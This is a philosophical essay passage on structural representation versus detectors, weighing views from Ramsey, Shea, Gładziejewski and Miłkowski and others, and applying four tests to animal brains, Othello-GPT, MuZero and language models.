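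Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie also start from resemblance, but they think the system's behaviour narrows down what a structure represents. They argue that resemblance explains how content can affect behaviour. A thermostat's metal strip bends more as the room gets warmer, so an engineer only has to connect it to the furnace to make the furnace respond correctly. They contrast the strip with a cell in a frog's visual system that fires when a fly passes. The firing makes the tongue shoot out whether or not a fly is present, so the cell's link to flies seems to have no effect of its own.

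Nirshberg and Shapiro answer that the same is true of the strip. If someone holds it in a bent position, the furnace responds to the bend, whatever the temperature. This reply seems right, so we need a further argument to show that resemblance has any effect.

William Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, starts from the job a representation does. Driftwood on an uninhabited beach may happen to trace the way to a nearby lake, but it becomes a map only when someone uses it as one. A theory of the brain has to explain how a structure can do the job of a map with nobody inside the head to read it. Ramsey thinks this is possible for structures that work like maps, but not for detectors, which simply respond to something.

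Ramsey compares many newer theories of the mind to early Copernican astronomy. Ptolemy's system needed solid spheres to hold the stars in place as they circled the Earth. In Copernicus's system the stars stood still, so the spheres were no longer needed, but he kept them. Ramsey thinks that neuroscientists and builders of neural networks have likewise kept the word "representation" in theories that no longer need it.

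In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, Facchin uses the example of a gun to show why detectors fail Ramsey's demand. The firing pin touches the cartridge when someone has pulled the trigger, and gunmakers put it there to do this. The pin indicates the state of the trigger, but it only transmits force, and we can fully understand it without calling it a representation.

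### A match that causes success

In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) try to show that a map works *because* it matches the terrain. They use an account of causation on which X causes Y if changing X alone would, in some circumstances, change Y. For example, X could be how closely a rat's internal map matches a maze, and Y how often the rat finds the food. If the rat fails more often the more we distort its map, the match is a cause of its success.

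A rat's internal map guides its turns through a maze, but whether the rat finds food depends on how well the map matches the maze. Suppose an experimenter could turn the map into its mirror image. The rat would turn right where it used to turn left, and it would miss the food. But if the experimenter also built a mirror image of the maze, the rat would find the food as often as before. The match therefore helps explain the rat's success, even though an experimenter can change it only by changing the map or the maze. We can't say whether a change to the map will help or harm the rat until we know how it affects the match.

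A closer match between an internal structure and its environment helps only up to a point. A map that showed everything would take too long to use, and a statistical model that fits past data too closely predicts new cases badly.

They also use the idea of a match to separate maps from detectors. Suppose the shape of the thermostat's strip at 33 degrees were closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34. The thermostat would work just as well if each shape still switched the furnace correctly, so it doesn't depend on the order of the shapes. But shuffling the towns on a road map would make the map useless.

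Gładziejewski and Miłkowski see another difference in what controls the behaviour. Someone who knows a route by heart turns left at the church because the church is there, while a stranger using satellite navigation turns left because of what happens inside the device. The device can also plan a journey for next month, before there is anything to respond to.

In 2018 the philosopher Nicholas Shea set two conditions for a match between an internal relation and an external one to be "exploitable". The system's later processing must respond systematically to the internal relation, and the external relation must matter to something that evolution, learning or design has shaped the system to do. In a rat's hippocampus, the internal relation is how much two place cells tend to fire together, and the external relation is how close two places are. The pebbles' weights fail the first condition because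 the van doesn't respond to them.

Shea's counterexample is vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher up than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can order the calls by the predators' usual height. But the monkeys respond to each call separately and never compare them, so the order of the calls doesn't represent anything, even though each call represents a predator.

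Shea doesn't count an internal quantity as a structural representation just because it rises and falls with an external one. A relation *between* representations must itself represent something, as when the link between two place cells stands for the closeness of two places. Shea also ties content to history, which awkwardly implies that if a perfect copy of a rat's map had formed by chance a moment ago, it would represent nothing, even if it guided the animal straight to the food.

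### Where detectors end and maps begin

Nirshberg and Shapiro think that detectors and maps differ only in degree. They imagine a weighing scale with a spring that gets a centimetre longer at each full gram and stays the same length in between. Its length is a homomorphic image of the weight, because it is the same at 1.2 grams as at 1.7 but keeps the order of the steps. Another spring lengthens only at every second gram, another at every fourth, and so on. The last one lengthens just once, at 100 kilograms, so it is a switch. They see no point in the series where the resemblance stops, and conclude that a detector is a very coarse map.

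Maley argues in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* that structural representations are just analog representations, such as liquid thermometers and clocks with hands, which often vary along a single dimension.

The springs illustrate well which relations a structure preserves, but Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's distinction concerns which relations a system uses. If the first spring got shorter at three grams and longer again at four, the shopkeeper could relabel the dial and go on weighing, as long as each length still matched only one weight. So by their test, even the finest spring in the series is a detector.

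Nirshberg and Shapiro also reply to the scrambled thermostat with the example of a 16-cell grid in which the four middle cells are active and form a square. Laying all 16 cells in a single row hides the square, but a process that still treats the same cells as neighbours will recover it. They suggest that the scrambled strip likewise keeps its resemblance to temperature for anyone with the right key. But one difference is that the process reading the cells has to track which cells are neighbours, whereas the furnace never has to track which temperatures are neighbours.

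Facchin's criticism is directed at a stricter account by Paweł Gładziejewski, which sets four conditions:

1. The internal structure matches its target.
2. The system exploits the match to guide its actions towards the target.
3. The structure can work when it is cut off from the target.
4. The system can detect the structure's errors.

Facchin argues that a modified smoke detector meets all four conditions. Suppose fires in a building also produce a heavy, poisonous smoke that stays near the floor, out of reach of the detector on the ceiling. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the fire burns and releases it slowly afterwards. A longer fire leaves more heavy smoke and more charge, so the alarm keeps ringing for about as long as the smoke remains. A timer corrects false alarms by switching the alarm off if a heat sensor detects no rise in temperature. Facchin says the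 capacitor is obviously just a battery, so the four conditions can't be enough for representation.

It is less obvious than Facchin suggests that the capacitor is not a representation. Calling it a battery explains why the alarm keeps ringing, but not why the engineer chose one that runs down in, say, twenty minutes instead of two. The engineer chose it because the smoke takes about twenty minutes to clear. If someone improves the ventilation, the alarm will keep ringing after the smoke has cleared, and it seems natural to say that the device misrepresents the smoke. Someone who accepts very simple representations can accept this one. It would still not be a structural representation under Shea's condition, because nothing in the device compares one level of charge with another.

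According to Artiga (2026), critics say that theories of representation count so many things as representations that the theories become trivial. Defenders respond by using structure to set a stricter standard.

### Content as a way of describing

Some philosophers think the dispute is more about descriptions than about brains. Frances Egan treats talk of content as a "gloss", a convenient way of presenting an explanation that would be complete without it. Others treat it as a useful fiction. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski admit that both views are compatible with the idea of similarity being helpful in explaining behaviour, so they want to show that similarity is a cause.

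*Representation Re-construed* proposes that scientists attribute natural representations only to systems they think of as organisms. This would explain why they say a frog's cell represents flies but not that a firing pin represents a trigger. It would also mean that whether Othello-GPT represents a board depends partly on whether we are willing to see a neural network as something like an organism.

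Such views leave only part of the question to the observer. Several interpretations of Virgo and colleagues' thermostat were consistent, but many others were not. Everyone in the dispute can also agree on what happens when a researcher changes the code for a disc or moves the patch of activity in a fly's brain.

### Getting it wrong

Most philosophers think that a representation must be able to misrepresent. A tide predictor can be wrong about the sea, whereas the height of the sea indicates the position of the moon but can't be wrong about it. It has been hard to explain how misrepresentation is possible, both for detectors and for maps.

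The frog's tongue also shoots out at small pellets. Suppose 99 of every 100 firings of the cell come from flies and one comes from a pellet. Fred Dretske, who developed the theory of indicators, originally said that a state indicates something only if the probability of that thing, given the state, is 1. Here

P(fly | firing) = 0.99

P(fly or pellet | firing) = 1.

By this definition, the cell indicates "fly or pellet", so it is never wrong. Dretske appealed to function to solve this problem. Natural selection connected the cell to the tongue because its firing correlated with the presence of flies, so firing at a pellet is an error.

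Resemblance has the same problem. If a map represents everything it fits, it can't be wrong about any of those things. Cummins can say that the error lies in applying the map to a city it doesn't fit. O'Brien and Opie rely on the behaviour the map guides, and Shea relies on what evolution or training has shaped the system to do. Nirshberg and Shapiro conclude that what a map represents depends on how it is used, as much as it does for a detector, so resemblance doesn't have the advantage its supporters claimed. They are probably right about how a structure comes to represent one thing rather than another. But a map can be wrong in more ways than a detector, because it can put two towns too close together or in the wrong order.

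Gładziejewski's fourth condition also requires that the system be able to detect the error itself. A fly can do something like this when a landmark shifts the patch of activity back into place. A trained network that receives no further feedback may be unable to detect its errors, even when a researcher can see that its board is wrong.

If content is an observer's description, a state is wrong only relative to an interpretation. For example, a thermostat with a broken heater has a false belief only if the observer's model assumes that the heater works.

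Leaving something out is different from getting it wrong. A railway map isn't inaccurate because it omits a footpath, but it would be if it showed a line between two stations that no train connects.

### Four tests

The table applies four tests to the cases described so far. The taxi network is the one that learned from random walks.

| Case | Relations preserved | Relations used | Usable when the thing is absent | Capable of error |
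|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's governor | The order of the higher engine speeds | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| The fly's ring | The angles between headings | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| The rat's map | Which places are close together | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Othello-GPT | Which discs are "mine" and "yours" on which squares | Yes, but by many local rules | Partly | Yes |
| The taxi network | Most of the links between intersections | Yes | Yes | Yes |
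| MuZero | What affects reward, value and the choice of move | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bechtel argued that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, because the valve can respond to the speed only through the arms. But a firing pin likewise responds to the shooter's finger only through the trigger, so the argument explains what the arms are for without showing that they are more than a detector. By Shea's standard they are not a structural representation, since the governor never compares one angle with another. Whether the arms can be wrong also depends on whether they represent the speed. If rust holds them down while the engine races, Bechtel can say that they misrepresent the speed, while van Gelder would say only that the governor is broken.

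The fly's ring also holds only one heading at a time, but the fly compares it with a stored goal. The angle between the two patches determines how far the fly turns, so a relation between internal states helps guide behaviour. The ring can keep a heading in darkness, when the fly can't see landmarks. No experiment described here shows a fly running the patch through turns it isn't making, which is why the entry is "partly".

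Because the offset is arbitrary, the patch's position is wrong only if it has drifted relative to the goal the fly stored earlier, as it can during a pause in the dark.

Ward (2026) proposes that a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can be separated from particular behaviours. The goal patch meets this condition because the same goal makes a fly turn left or right depending on which way it is facing. A thermostat's "on" state, by contrast, always has the same result.

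It is not yet clear whether the rat uses the relations between places in its map. Place cells fire in sequences that lead to distant places, so the map of a place can clearly be active while the rat is elsewhere. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski suggest that the rat may simulate several routes in this way and choose the shortest. Experiments so far show that changing the rat's apparent position changes its behaviour, but not that the links between places determine its route. A decisive experiment would distort those links and measure how often the rat got lost.

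Even if Othello-GPT has a separate detector for each of the 64 squares, it uses them together, so they form more of a map than the monkeys' calls do. A move's legality depends on several squares in a line, and changing one disc in the network changes which moves it predicts elsewhere. The network may combine the squares through hundreds of local rules, but it still combines them. It normally works out the board from a list of moves it receives. When it generates its own game, it has to track a board that exists nowhere else, though similar networks made more errors when they had to produce two moves at a time, which is a reason for caution.

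The taxi network does this more convincingly, because it generates the whole route of a taxi that doesn't exist. Its wrong turns are also easier to understand as errors about the taxi's location than as random errors.

MuZero passes the last three tests easily. Its search runs through moves that nobody has made, and its predictions about unfamiliar actions are often wrong. But its hidden states don't have to correspond to board positions, so the safest claim is that MuZero represents how well the game will go after certain moves. How much of the board it also represents remains open.

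### Language models

Large language models raise the same questions. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could recover the latitude and longitude of real places from a language model's activity. Most of the philosophers discussed above would want more evidence before calling this representation, as the title does, because a probe shows that relations are preserved but not that the model uses them.

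In *Can Structural Correspondences Ground Real World Representational Content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iwan Williams argues that a match between a model's internal states and the world isn't enough for those states to represent the world, but that it could be enough if the model exploits the match in a way that explains its success at some task. But a model trained only on text seems to have only textual tasks. If its task is to predict the next word, its internal map of Europe might represent how people write about cities rather than the cities themselves.

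Training rewarded the taxi network for predicting lists of directions, and the network had no direct contact with the streets. But the lists get their pattern from how the streets connect, and an internal map of the streets explains the network's success better than any simple fact about the lists. This seems a good reason to say that the network represents the streets, although someone with a stricter view of function could insist that it represents only the pattern in the lists.

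In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training a model on human preferences can give its internal states functions that involve the world. For instance, if people reward answers for being true, training will favour internal states that track the facts. They think training on text alone may sometimes have this effect too, in limited domains.

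Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). A model may link the different appearances of one thing, keep track of facts as they change, or find a compact rule behind many facts. They think research on the internals of language models gives evidence of all three, but that the models also rely on many different mechanisms at once, in a way that differs from human thought.

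Given these arguments, a single answer is unlikely to hold for all language models or for everything one model describes. A model might have a usable map of European cities but nothing similar for the rooms of a house described in a story. To test whether it uses the city map, researchers could move a city on that map and check whether the model's answers about distances and routes change to match. The worry about purely textual tasks is also weaker for models that run programs or operate other tools, because their success depends on more than the text they produce.

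### Representation and consciousness

None of the four tests requires conscious experience, and things that hardly anyone considers conscious can pass them. A satellite navigation device preserves the relations between streets, uses them to find a route, can plan journeys that nobody is making, and can treat a closed road as open. Even a plant has a daily clock that keeps cycling in constant darkness, roughly in step with a day that it can't detect.

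Human brains, too, can represent things without awareness. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects they say they cannot see. Some philosophers hold that conscious experience is a kind of representation, but because of cases like these they add further conditions, such as that the content must be available for forming beliefs and making decisions.

A good match between a system's internal structure and the outside world would not tell us whether the system has experiences, even if Hayek was right that a sensory quality consists only of its relations to other qualities. Those relations hold within the system and need not match anything outside it. Violet looks close to red, for example, although their wavelengths are not close.
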